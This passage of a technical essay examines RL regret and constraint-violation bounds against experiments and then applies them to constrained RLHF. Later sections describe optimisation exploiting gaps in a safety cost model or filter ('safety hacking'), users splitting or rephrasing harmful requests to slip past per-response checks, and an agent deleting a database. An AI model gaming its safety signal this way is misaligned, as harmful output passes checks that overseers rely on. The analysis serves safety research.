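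These bounds are not evidence that the algorithms perform badly, because an upper bound has to hold in the worst environment that satisfies the assumptions. After a million steps with $d=H=10$, OPDOP's bound is 3.2 million, while the largest possible loss is one million, so the actual loss could be 1,000 or 900,000. Only a lower bound or an experiment could show that the algorithm fails. In Kitamura and colleagues' random linear MDPs, with five features and four steps, the threshold at slack 1 is 12.8 million episodes. But in their runs, which used smaller bonuses than the theorem requires, regret was already growing more slowly, and the agent stopped using its safe policy after about 10,000 episodes.

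OPSE-LCMDP's safety claim holds from the first episode, but its regret bound becomes informative only later. Until then, an agent could repeat its safe policy, learn almost nothing, and still satisfy the theorem. With $d=H=10$ and slack 1, it could do this for about ten million episodes.

Kitamura and colleagues say it is unclear whether their bound's dependence on $d$ and $H$ is too loose. They had no earlier bound of this kind to compare it with, and nobody has proved a matching lower bound.

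### A test on 155 tasks

A vacuous bound could still put tasks in the right order of difficulty. Testing this requires many tasks whose bounds can be computed, but for many popular benchmarks even the number of states was unknown. To fill this gap, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic tasks with complete tables of their states, transitions and rewards: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games and 33 MiniGrid mazes. A program visited every reachable state, tens of millions of them in the largest tasks. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps because longer ones would have made some tables too large.

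They trained PPO and DQN on every task for five million steps and recorded how many steps each needed to have a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. PPO found one in 95 tasks and DQN in 117. They compared these step counts with several formulas from the theory, including $SAH$, the bound for optimistic exploration in a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode.

The optimistic bound was surprisingly close in absolute terms, typically within a factor of 20 of the measured number of steps for PPO and 31 for DQN. But it ranked the tasks poorly. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.26 for PPO and 0.31 for DQN.

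The bound also barely helped to predict whether an agent would succeed at all. With the best possible cut-off, its predictions were right for 67% of tasks for PPO and 77% for DQN, compared with 61% and 75% for always guessing success.

One reason is that $SAH$ doesn't depend on the rewards. In the worst case, an optimistic agent has to try every entry in the table, so the size of the table determines how long it needs. PPO and DQN explore mostly at random, and whether this works depends on where the rewards are.

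### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues found a property that separated easy tasks from hard ones much better. In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would give the highest expected total reward if all later actions were random. PPO solved 77% of these tasks and 29% of the others.

They built a simple algorithm around this property, called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At each step of the episode, GORP tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions, continues with random actions to the end, and repeats this $m$ times per sequence. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward and moves on to the next step. This takes $H^2A^k m$ steps in total. Let $m_k$ be the smallest number of repetitions that gives GORP an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is

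$$H_{\text{eff}}=\min_k\,\big(k+\log_A m_k\big),$$

and GORP then needs $H^2A^{H_{\text{eff}}}$ steps. A task with a small effective horizon is one where a short search followed by random actions is enough to tell good actions from bad ones.

Suppose the warehouse robot has to make ten turns, left or right, and only one of the 1,024 routes leads to the dock. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the dock, a robot that makes the correct first turn and then drives at random gets there on average once in 512 attempts. GORP with $k=1$ needs about 240 repetitions per action, so the effective horizon is about $1+\log_2 240$, or nearly 9.

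Now suppose the robot earns 1 for every correct turn until its first mistake. One attempt per action is then enough, because a correct turn earns at least 1 more than a wrong one, whatever happens afterwards. The effective horizon is 1, with $k=1$ and $m=1$. It stays at 1 even if the robot receives all this reward at the end of the episode, because the random continuations also run to the end.

| Reward | Effective horizon | Steps GORP needs | Optimistic bound $SAH$ |
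|---|---|---|---|
| only at the dock | about 9 | about 48,000 | 20,460 |
| for each correct turn | 1 | 200 | 20,460 |
| for each correct turn, paid at the end | 1 | 200 | 20,460 |

The optimistic bound is the same in all three rows because the map is the same.

In BRIDGE, the formula based on the effective horizon ranked the tasks almost as well as one deep RL agent's results ranked them for the other:

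| Predictor | Rank correlation, PPO | Typical factor, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical factor, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over all tasks | 0.24 | $7\times10^{10}$ | 0.15 | $6\times10^{10}$ |
| Time for random actions to cover every state | 0.35 | $6\times10^{6}$ | 0.27 | $4\times10^{6}$ |
| Planning window | 0.69 | $1\times10^{5}$ | 0.58 | $8\times10^{4}$ |
| Optimistic exploration | 0.26 | 20 | 0.31 | 31 |
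| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 0.74 | 67 |
| The other agent's measured steps | 0.77 | 2.3 | 0.77 | 2.3 |

The planning window counts how many steps of reward an agent must consider to act well. In the robot example, it is 1 if each correct turn earns a reward immediately and 10 if the reward comes at the end. The correlations cover only the tasks that the agent solved. The effective horizon correctly predicted success or failure for 86% of tasks with both agents.

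A correlation across such different tasks might come from something other than the rewards, so Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the rewards while keeping the mazes the same. They made 77 versions of the 33 MiniGrid tasks by adding rewards for progress that leave the optimal policy unchanged. Bounds that ignore rewards predict no effect. The effects predicted by the effective horizon correlated with the measured effects at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window's predictions did worse for PPO, at 0.20, but better for DQN, at 0.70. These results are better evidence that rewards matter than that the effective horizon is the right way to measure their effect.

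The formula is also of little use for forecasting. Computing the effective horizon exactly requires the full table, and someone who has the table can solve the task without training an agent. The effective horizon also does not account for generalisation, an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar states.

### How far this tests the linear theory

The optimistic bound in BRIDGE is tabular and contains no feature map, so its low correlation doesn't directly show that a linear bound would rank tasks badly. But a linear bound would have trouble on these tasks because they are deterministic. As the argument about learned features showed, the number of features in a deterministic task has to be close to the number of distinct next states. With a million such states, three actions and a horizon of 100 steps, $SAH$ is $3\times10^8$, while the regret bound of Jin and colleagues,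 $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, would become informative only after about $10^{24}$ steps. The linear bound would therefore lose the close match in scale that $SAH$ has with the measurements.

BRIDGE also measured only reward, and none of the formulas contains a cost or a budget.

### Randomness and neural networks

GORP needs to return to exactly the same state many times, so it fails if the environment is random. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replace its averages with regression. Their algorithm, SQIRL, learns a policy one step of the episode at a time:

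1. Collect episodes with the policy learned so far for the early steps and random actions for the rest.
2. Fit a network to predict the total reward that follows each state and action under random behaviour.
3. Apply $k-1$ rounds of value backup, fitting the network again after each.
4. Fix the best predicted action in each state for the current step, and move on to the next.

The regression only has to be accurate on average over the states that the agent visits, which neural networks often achieve.

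The analysis gives a bound for linear MDPs, among other cases, which makes a direct comparison with optimistic algorithms possible. Scale the rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the two approaches need at most about

$$\frac{k\,H^3\,d\,A^{\bar H_k}}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ steps for SQIRL}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for optimistic exploration.}$$

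Here $\bar H_k=k+\log_A(1/\Delta_k^2)$ is the stochastic version of the effective horizon, and $\Delta_k$ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best after $k-1$ backups. A small difference takes many samples to detect.

In the ten-turn warehouse, 1,024 features are enough, one for each choice at the last turn. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the optimistic bound is about $10^{10}$ steps regardless of where the rewards are. If each correct turn earns 0.1, the smallest difference is 0.1, so $\bar H_1$ is 7.6 and SQIRL's bound is $2\times10^9$. If the only reward is at the dock, the best choice is $k=10$, with $\bar H_{10}=10$, and SQIRL's bound is $10^{11}$. Of the two versions, random exploration has the better guarantee only in the easy one, although both are linear in the same features.

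To test this in random environments, Laidlaw and colleagues gave the BRIDGE tasks "sticky" actions. At every step, there was a 25% chance that the previous action repeated itself. In more than half of the tasks, an agent that followed the values of the random policy still obtained at least 95% of the best reward. They ran four algorithms for five million steps each:

| Algorithm | Tasks solved, out of 155 |
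|---|---|
| PPO | 96 |
| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed. Its sample use had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, compared with 0.48 between PPO's and DQN's.

These correlations compare algorithms with each other, not a computed bound with an agent. They show that the same tasks tend to be easy for SQIRL and PPO, so the reasons for SQIRL's success may also apply to PPO. The researchers also tuned $k$ and $m$ separately for each task to find the smallest values that worked, but tuned the deep RL agents only lightly. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep RL, not as a practical competitor.

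### Two sources of difficulty

Regret bounds often depend on properties of a task other than its size. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) introduces Colosseum, a benchmark whose tasks are small enough to compute such properties. One is the diameter, which measures how hard a task is to explore. It is the expected number of steps to get from one state to another by the best route, for the pair of states where this number is largest. Another is the value norm, which measures the noise in the data from which an agent learns values. It is the largest standard deviation of the next state's value after any action.

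The diameter and the value norm can move in opposite directions. In one experiment, raising the probability that a grid world replaced the agent's action with a random one made a particular cell much harder to reach, so the diameter rose steeply. But choices also mattered less, and the value norm fell. The regret of an agent tuned for each grid rose more slowly than the diameter. A bound that contains only one of these quantities could therefore rank the difficulty of such tasks wrongly, even for an algorithm it covers.

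Conserva and Rauber then ran agents with theoretical guarantees for up to 500,000 steps on 20 tasks in each of four settings, with 20 random seeds. For UCRL2, the most consistent of them in tasks without episodes, regret was higher where both the diameter and the value norm were higher. But a guarantee did not indicate good performance at this length of training. In the two settings with episodes, optimistic Q-learning averaged a normalised regret of 0.81 and 0.83, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to about 1. Posterior sampling, which also has a guarantee, averaged 0.30 and 0.35.

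Four neural agents received a vector that identified the current state, instead of access to the table. DQN did best, and its regret depended more on the diameter than on the value norm. The reverse was true for the other three. This is some evidence that quantities from tabular theory affect neural agents too, but it comes from plots of 20 small tasks without a correlation coefficient. BootDQN, one of the four agents, also often exceeded the 40-minute time limit on runs, so its regret partly reflects slow computation.

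### Why rankings change with the amount of data

Linear theory may also explain how the *ranking of agents* depends on the length of training. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, starts from a regret bound for linear value estimates that are not quite complete. Leaving out the episode length, constants and logarithms, it is

$$d\sqrt K+\sqrt d\,\mathcal I\,K,$$

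where $\mathcal I$, the inherent Bellman error, measures how far the backup of a linear function can be from the nearest linear function. The first term is the cost of learning $d$ weights. The second, like the misspecification term in the bound of Jin and colleagues, never averages out. A matching lower bound holds once $K$ is large enough, so this formula describes the worst case and not just a loose limit.

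A larger model usually has more features and a smaller error. Compare a model with 25 features and an error of 0.02 with one that has 100 features and an error of 0.001:

| Episodes | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 18,000 | 33,000 |
| 10 million | 1.08 million | 0.42 million |

The small model has the lower regret up to about 700,000 episodes, and the large one does after that. Korkmaz proves that such reversals occur for some choices of dimension and error.

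Distributional agents, which learn the whole distribution of future reward, had performed best on Atari after 200 million frames, so researchers studying learning from little data used them as the baseline. Korkmaz trained several older agents for only 100,000 interactions and found that the dueling network, a simpler design from 2016, had a median score of 0.23, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. The three distributional agents had median scores between 0.05 and 0.09. By mean score, however, one distributional agent was slightly ahead of the dueling network, at 0.31 against 0.29.

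The theorem shows that a reversal is possible, but Korkmaz didn't use it to predict this one. Nobody measured $d$ or $\mathcal I$ for the Atari networks, and the paper's regret curves plot the formula with chosen values. The theorem also compares the worst environment for one model size with the worst for another, while the Atari agents all played the same games. To turn the explanation into a prediction, an experimenter would have to estimate both quantities from networks early in training and forecast the number of frames at which the ranking of two agents reverses.

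### A missing test for violations

No study seems to have compared computed violation bounds with the measured violations of neural agents across many tasks, as BRIDGE did for reward. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), for example, proves a worst-case violation bound for its deep RL agent that is tighter than CPO's and plots the agent's cost against a limit of 25, but it doesn't show whether tasks with a larger bound have more violations.

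Such a test could use random linear MDPs like those of Kitamura and colleagues, where the number of features is known and the environment satisfies the theorem's assumptions exactly. A neural agent would see only a description of the state and would have to learn its own features. Any failure of the prediction would then be due to the agent and not to misspecification.

The experimenter would vary one quantity at a time. Over $K$ episodes, OPDOP's violation bound is $dH^3\sqrt K$, so doubling the number of features should double the total violation, doubling the episode length should multiply it by eight, and running four times as many episodes should double it. These ratios don't depend on the unknown constant in the theorem. Testing the size of the bound too would require tiny tasks. With eight features and five-step episodes, OPDOP's regret bound becomes informative after 200,000 steps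 if the logarithm is set to one and after about 130 million if it isn't, which a fast simulator could still run.

A table of transitions also lets an experimenter compute the exact expected cost of any policy, including a neural one. This removes a source of error in measuring violations, because the bounds concern *expected* cost, which an experimenter without a table has to estimate from sample episodes. If each estimate has a standard error of 3, a policy exactly on budget will appear to exceed it by 1.2 on average under the excess-only measure, which counts only the overestimates. Over 10,000 episodes, that adds 12,000 units of false violation.

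The budget has to be tight enough for violations to occur. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the theoretical assumption that violations become exponentially rarer with depth, using agents trained without a constraint. The test was inconclusive because only 11% to 18% of episodes on three Safety Gymnasium tasks had any violation. Training an unconstrained agent first would show which budgets are tight enough.

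Each task should be run with OPDOP using the theorem's bonus, OPDOP using a smaller bonus set by hand, and PPO-Lagrangian. If the bound ranks the tasks correctly for OPDOP but not for PPO-Lagrangian, the theory describes its own algorithm but not the neural one. The bound should also be compared with a simple baseline, such as the amount by which the unconstrained agent exceeds the budget. If the baseline ranks the tasks just as well, the theorem adds nothing to the prediction. About 100 tasks would be needed, because with only 20, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation above 0.3 or below -0.3 about a fifth of the time.

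Counting violations separately for early and late training would be useful. Early violations come largely from exploration, so a version of the effective horizon that includes cost might predict them. Late violations often come from oscillation of the multiplier, which a formula based only on properties of the task would not account for. A better predictor might have to include measurements of the agent itself, as the kernel forecasts of diverging value estimates did.

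## What the theorems assume about costs, observations and safe fallbacks

In the test proposed above, the experimenter writes the environment, so the costs are exact, the agent sees the state, and the environment resets before each episode. The theorems make the same assumptions. They also assume that the environment never changes and, to guarantee zero violations, that a safe policy or action is already known. These conditions are unrelated to neural networks, so the guarantees would still depend on them even if an agent's features met every linear condition. Language models trained by reinforcement learning are a good example because they come closer to meeting the linear conditions than most deep RL agents do.

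### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well with that network. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a separate cost. Their crowdworkers marked each response as safe or harmful, checking 14 categories such as violence and financial crime. They also ranked responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harm labels and rankings trained a cost model $C$. For a prompt $x$ with a more harmful response $y_1$ and a less harmful one $y_2$, the cost model minimises

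$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(x,y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s_i$ is $+1$ if the crowdworkers marked response $i$ as harmful and $-1$ if they marked it as safe. Harmful responses therefore get positive costs and safe ones negative costs, and worse responses get higher costs.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they constrained the average cost instead, at 0 in the first round of training and at $-3$ in the next two. They trained with PPO-Lagrangian, using a running average of the cost to update the multiplier. Safe responses can offset harmful ones under this constraint. If 90% of responses cost $-5$ and 10% cost $+10$, the average is $-3.5$, which meets even the $-3$ limit.

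They trained the model Alpaca-7B for three rounds, collecting new human labels each time and, from the second round on, adding prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

This setting satisfies the linear conditions on the environment almost by construction. If a whole response counts as one action, each episode has a single decision and there are no later values to back up. The reward and cost models are language models with a single linear output, and they stay frozen while the policy trains. Joining their last hidden layers gives a known feature map in which both scores are exactly linear, apart from a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The misspecification is zero as long as "cost" means the cost model's output, but this leaves open how far that output is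 from real harm.

### Whether fine-tuned language models are lazy

The policy is also a neural network, and the theory of wide networks covers it only if training stays in the lazy regime. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether training stays lazy in supervised learning. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class, and found lazy behaviour consistently in eight. The lazy behaviour depended on phrasing the task as filling in a missing word, which the model had already learned to do. They attribute this to the fact that a model that can nearly solve a task doesn't need to change much.

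Their criteria were lenient. The linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel counted as fixed if its average relative change was below 2, so an entry could change by more than its original size. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning is not always close to linear, but finds that penalizing movement away from the pre-trained weights makes it close to linear.

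The best evidence on reinforcement learning is still the test by Nguyen and colleagues, in which models trained on tasks such as mathematics and coding stayed close to their linear approximations. Other findings are weaker evidence. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning often changes only 5% to 20% of a model's weights, but the number of changed weights doesn't determine whether a model stays close to its linear approximation. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, one model fine-tuned on worked examples kept 69.5% of its weights unchanged and was far from its linear approximation, while a model trained by reinforcement learning on code kept only 45.5% unchanged and was close to it. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the weights move along nearly straight lines during training. That is a different kind of linearity, because a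 network's output can change nonlinearly even when its weights move in a straight line.

Nguyen and colleagues compared models with their linear approximations, but none of the models had been trained under a cost constraint, so it is unknown whether laziness extends to safety training. If it does, it might be a drawback. In a smaller experiment, they pre-trained an image classifier on data in which some classes were rare, then continued with reinforcement learning. The rarer a class had been in the pre-training data, the longer the network took to learn it. A lazy language model might be similarly slow to learn to refuse an unusual kind of harmful request.

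### Harm that the cost model misses

The proofs define harm by the cost signal. Both the confidence width and the multiplier depend only on recorded costs, so more data narrows the confidence interval around a cost that may be wrong.

Suppose that at most 2% of a model's responses may be harmful, and that a response costs 1 if the cost model flags it and 0 otherwise. Safe responses may offset harmful ones up to that share. Before training, 1,000 of every 10,000 responses are harmful. The cost model flags 700 of them, misses 300, and raises no false alarms. Training reduces the flagged responses to exactly 200, so the measured violation is zero. The true violation depends on what happens to the harm that the cost model misses:

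| Missed harm | Flagged | Missed | Harmful in total | True excess over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion | 200 | 86 | 286 | 86 |
| stays the same | 200 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| doubles | 200 | 600 | 800 | 600 |

An engineer who corrected for the original miss rate of 30% would expect 286 harmful responses. But the multiplier does not penalize harm that the cost model misses, and the reward may encourage it. Under the annotation guidelines for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a successor for models that also process images, raters must ignore safety when they score helpfulness and give a plain refusal 0 out of 3. A full answer to a dangerous question therefore earns a higher reward than a refusal if the cost model misses the harm. If missed harm doubles, a million responses include 60,000 more harmful ones than the budget allows.

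Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, measured a similar effect without any training. They sampled up to 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts, discarded those that a safety filter rejected, and kept the one with the highest reward. They then used a separate classifier to check whether that response was harmful. With a reward model from the Safe RLHF project, the share of harmful responses rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model, it fell to 6.8%, although the sampled responses and the filter were the same. Optimising for reward can therefore increase or decrease the harm that the filter misses, depending on which responses the reward model scores highly.

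In the worst case, a small error in the filter is enough to make the policy unsafe, because optimisation can find the few harmful responses that pass, just as an agent maximising reward finds the few unsafe actions that pass a pessimistic check. Wachi and colleagues also prove that staying close to the original model limits the damage. If a share $\kappa$ of the original model's passing responses is harmful, a policy that produces only passing responses can raise that share by at most $\sqrt{D\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$, where $D$ is the chi-squared divergence between the policy's responses and the original model's passing responses. With $\kappa=3\%$, the harmful share is at most about 8% for $D=0.1$ and 20% for $D=1$.

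In Safe RLHF, the cost model's accuracy at telling safe from harmful responses was 95.62% in the first round, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. The drop coincided with the introduction of prompts designed to provoke harm. The 2.45% harm rate from human judgement suggests that missed harm did not become common, and new labels in every round can help correct the cost model's mistakes. But crowdworkers supplied both the human judgements and the cost model's training labels, so any harm they do not recognise would be missing from both. They also agreed with one another about safety only 66.53% of the time.

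### A guarantee for the learned cost

Several successors handle the constraint differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and trades reward against cost when the model generates a response. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier and tests the method on a small model with 70 million weights. It uses the cost model from the Safe RLHF project, so it inherits that model's errors.

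Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical guarantee. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains against a deliberately inflated cost and then tests the finished model on prompts it has not used. From $m$ responses with average cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, it computes the upper limit

$$\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

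where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, and returns the model only if this limit is within the budget. With 4,000 responses, an average of $-0.5$, a standard deviation of 5 and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the upper limit is about $-0.4$, so the model passes a budget of 0.

This guarantee doesn't require a feature map or lazy training, because the test treats the network as a black box. In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. But the guarantee covers only the average output of the *cost model* for the finished policy, so a policy from the table above could pass the test with 600 missed harmful responses in every 10,000. The guarantee also doesn't cover harm during training.

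### States that the agent cannot see

The regressions in the proofs treat every visit to the same features as a sample with the same expected outcome. This assumption fails when the outcome also depends on something the features leave out. Suppose a light at the warehouse entrance shows whether people are working in a certain aisle. The robot passes the light 200 steps before it reaches the aisle but remembers only its last 50 observations. A trip down the aisle costs 0.6 on busy days, which are 30% of all days, and nothing on quiet days. The regression correctly estimates the average cost as 0.18, so the aisle appears to meet the limit of 0.35 per trip, even though every trip on a busy day exceeds it.

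Researchers call such a problem a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, analyse a neural agent that treats its last $\ell$ actions and observations as if they were the state. They assume that older events matter less and less. Two histories with the same last $\ell$ steps must lead to beliefs about the hidden state that differ by at most $(1-\rho)^\ell$ in total variation, for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The error from replacing the real process with this model is then at most

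$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(1-\rho)^\ell,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. With $r_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$, the bound is vacuous until the agent remembers 51 steps, and it falls below 1 at 94 steps.

A second mismatch arises in training because the value network learns from real trajectories, while the analysis defines the correct values in the simplified model. The network's error bound has a separate term for this mismatch, alongside terms for the network's design and for limited data. A longer memory removes that term as long as the assumption holds, but more data and a wider network do not. The warehouse light violates the assumption because the information it gives does not fade during the trip.

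Over $N$ steps, the regret is of order $N^{5/6}$ if the memory is long enough and the network's width is at least $N^2$, which is a trillion units for a million steps. In a small maze with 11 positions and seven distinct observations, all the agents did poorly when they remembered only one step. Remembering two steps helped a great deal, and remembering four added little more. The theorem and the experiment cover only reward, so neither bounds constraint violations.

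The same problem arises with language models. Dai and colleagues trained on single exchanges, and their cost model scores each response given only its prompt. A user who splits a dangerous request into several harmless-looking questions may get the full answer through responses that each have a negative cost.

### Restarts and changing environments

Restarting after each episode gives the learner repeated attempts from the same starting conditions and stops damage in one episode from carrying over to the next. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the agent returns to the start with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step during training. The influence of its initial position after $k$ steps is then at most $\gamma^k$, which for $\gamma=0.99$ is below 1% after 459 steps. Analyses without restarts usually have to assume that this influence fades in a similar way.

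A chat model that answers separate questions restarts in this sense, but an agent that manages a company's files does not. If the agent deletes the only copy of a database, later episodes begin without it, yet the theorem counts only the cost incurred in the episode with the deletion.

The proofs also assume that the environment stays the same, because they pool the data from all episodes in one regression. For example, suppose the pessimistic robot has made 99 trips down the main aisle at a cost of 0.1 each, with a width multiplier of 1 and a limit of 0.35. If people start working there and the cost rises to 0.6, the check approves another 52 trips before it rejects the aisle. After 9,999 earlier trips, it approves about 9,400 more, so a longer safe record delays the robot's response to the change. Discarding old data would speed up the response, but the widths would then stop shrinking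 and the regret proof would fail.

Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes that prompts have the same distribution in testing and in use, and warn that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. Suppose a model responds harmfully to half of all attack prompts and to no others. If 1% of the test prompts are attacks, 0.5% of its responses are harmful. If a working attack spreads online after the model passes the test, and attacks rise to 20% of prompts, 10% of the same model's responses are harmful.

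### When the fallback is not safe

If the cost budget is 25 and the policy assumed to be safe has a true cost of 26, a zero-violation algorithm exceeds the budget in every episode where it falls back on that policy.

Refusing to answer works as a safe fallback for a language model on many chat requests. But refusing can be harmful when someone needs urgent medical advice, and a cost model trained to detect harmful content may not count that harm. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may do more harm than one that finishes.

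HC-RLHF instead falls back on returning "No Solution Found" if the finished model fails the test, and the theorem counts this result as safe. Chittepu and colleagues leave the next step to the practitioner, who may go back to the base model. That model may be far from safe. Before Safe RLHF, for example, more than half of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts were harmful. The practitioner may also retrain and test again. If each unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%, even with new test data every time.

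### Separating errors of learning from errors of specification

A theorist can reply that no theorem could guarantee more, because any guarantee depends on some definition of harm, and a conditional guarantee at least makes its conditions explicit. If the algorithm meets its conditions and harm still occurs, the fault probably lies in the cost signal or another assumption about the world, rather than in the learning. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes specification error, in which the cost leaves out a hazard, from cost underestimation, in which the cost includes the hazard but the agent's model predicts too little of it. It notes that simulating the specified costs cannot reveal a hazard they omit.

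An engineer can use this distinction to decide what to repair. If the cost model's average on new responses is over budget, the training has failed or the prompts have changed, and a better optimiser or newer data may help. If the average is within budget but people find harm, the cost model needs new labels. Asking people to check responses that the cost model did not flag can reveal such harm. In the example where missed harm doubles, 600 of the 9,800 unflagged responses are harmful, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 31 harmful ones. The engineer can check for hidden states in a similar way, by lengthening the agent's memory and seeing whether its performance improves, as Huang and colleagues' separate error terms suggest.

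This reply is convincing for common kinds of harm that people can recognise, but rare harm is much harder to find. A sample of 500 responses has only about a 5% chance of including a kind of harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses, and a model that answers a million questions a day would produce that harm about 100 times a day. The separation is also less clear for most deep RL agents, because they have no guarantee for the learning either. But the engineer can still compare measured cost with human judgement, and a held-out test like the one in HC-RLHF can bound the measured cost without linear theory.
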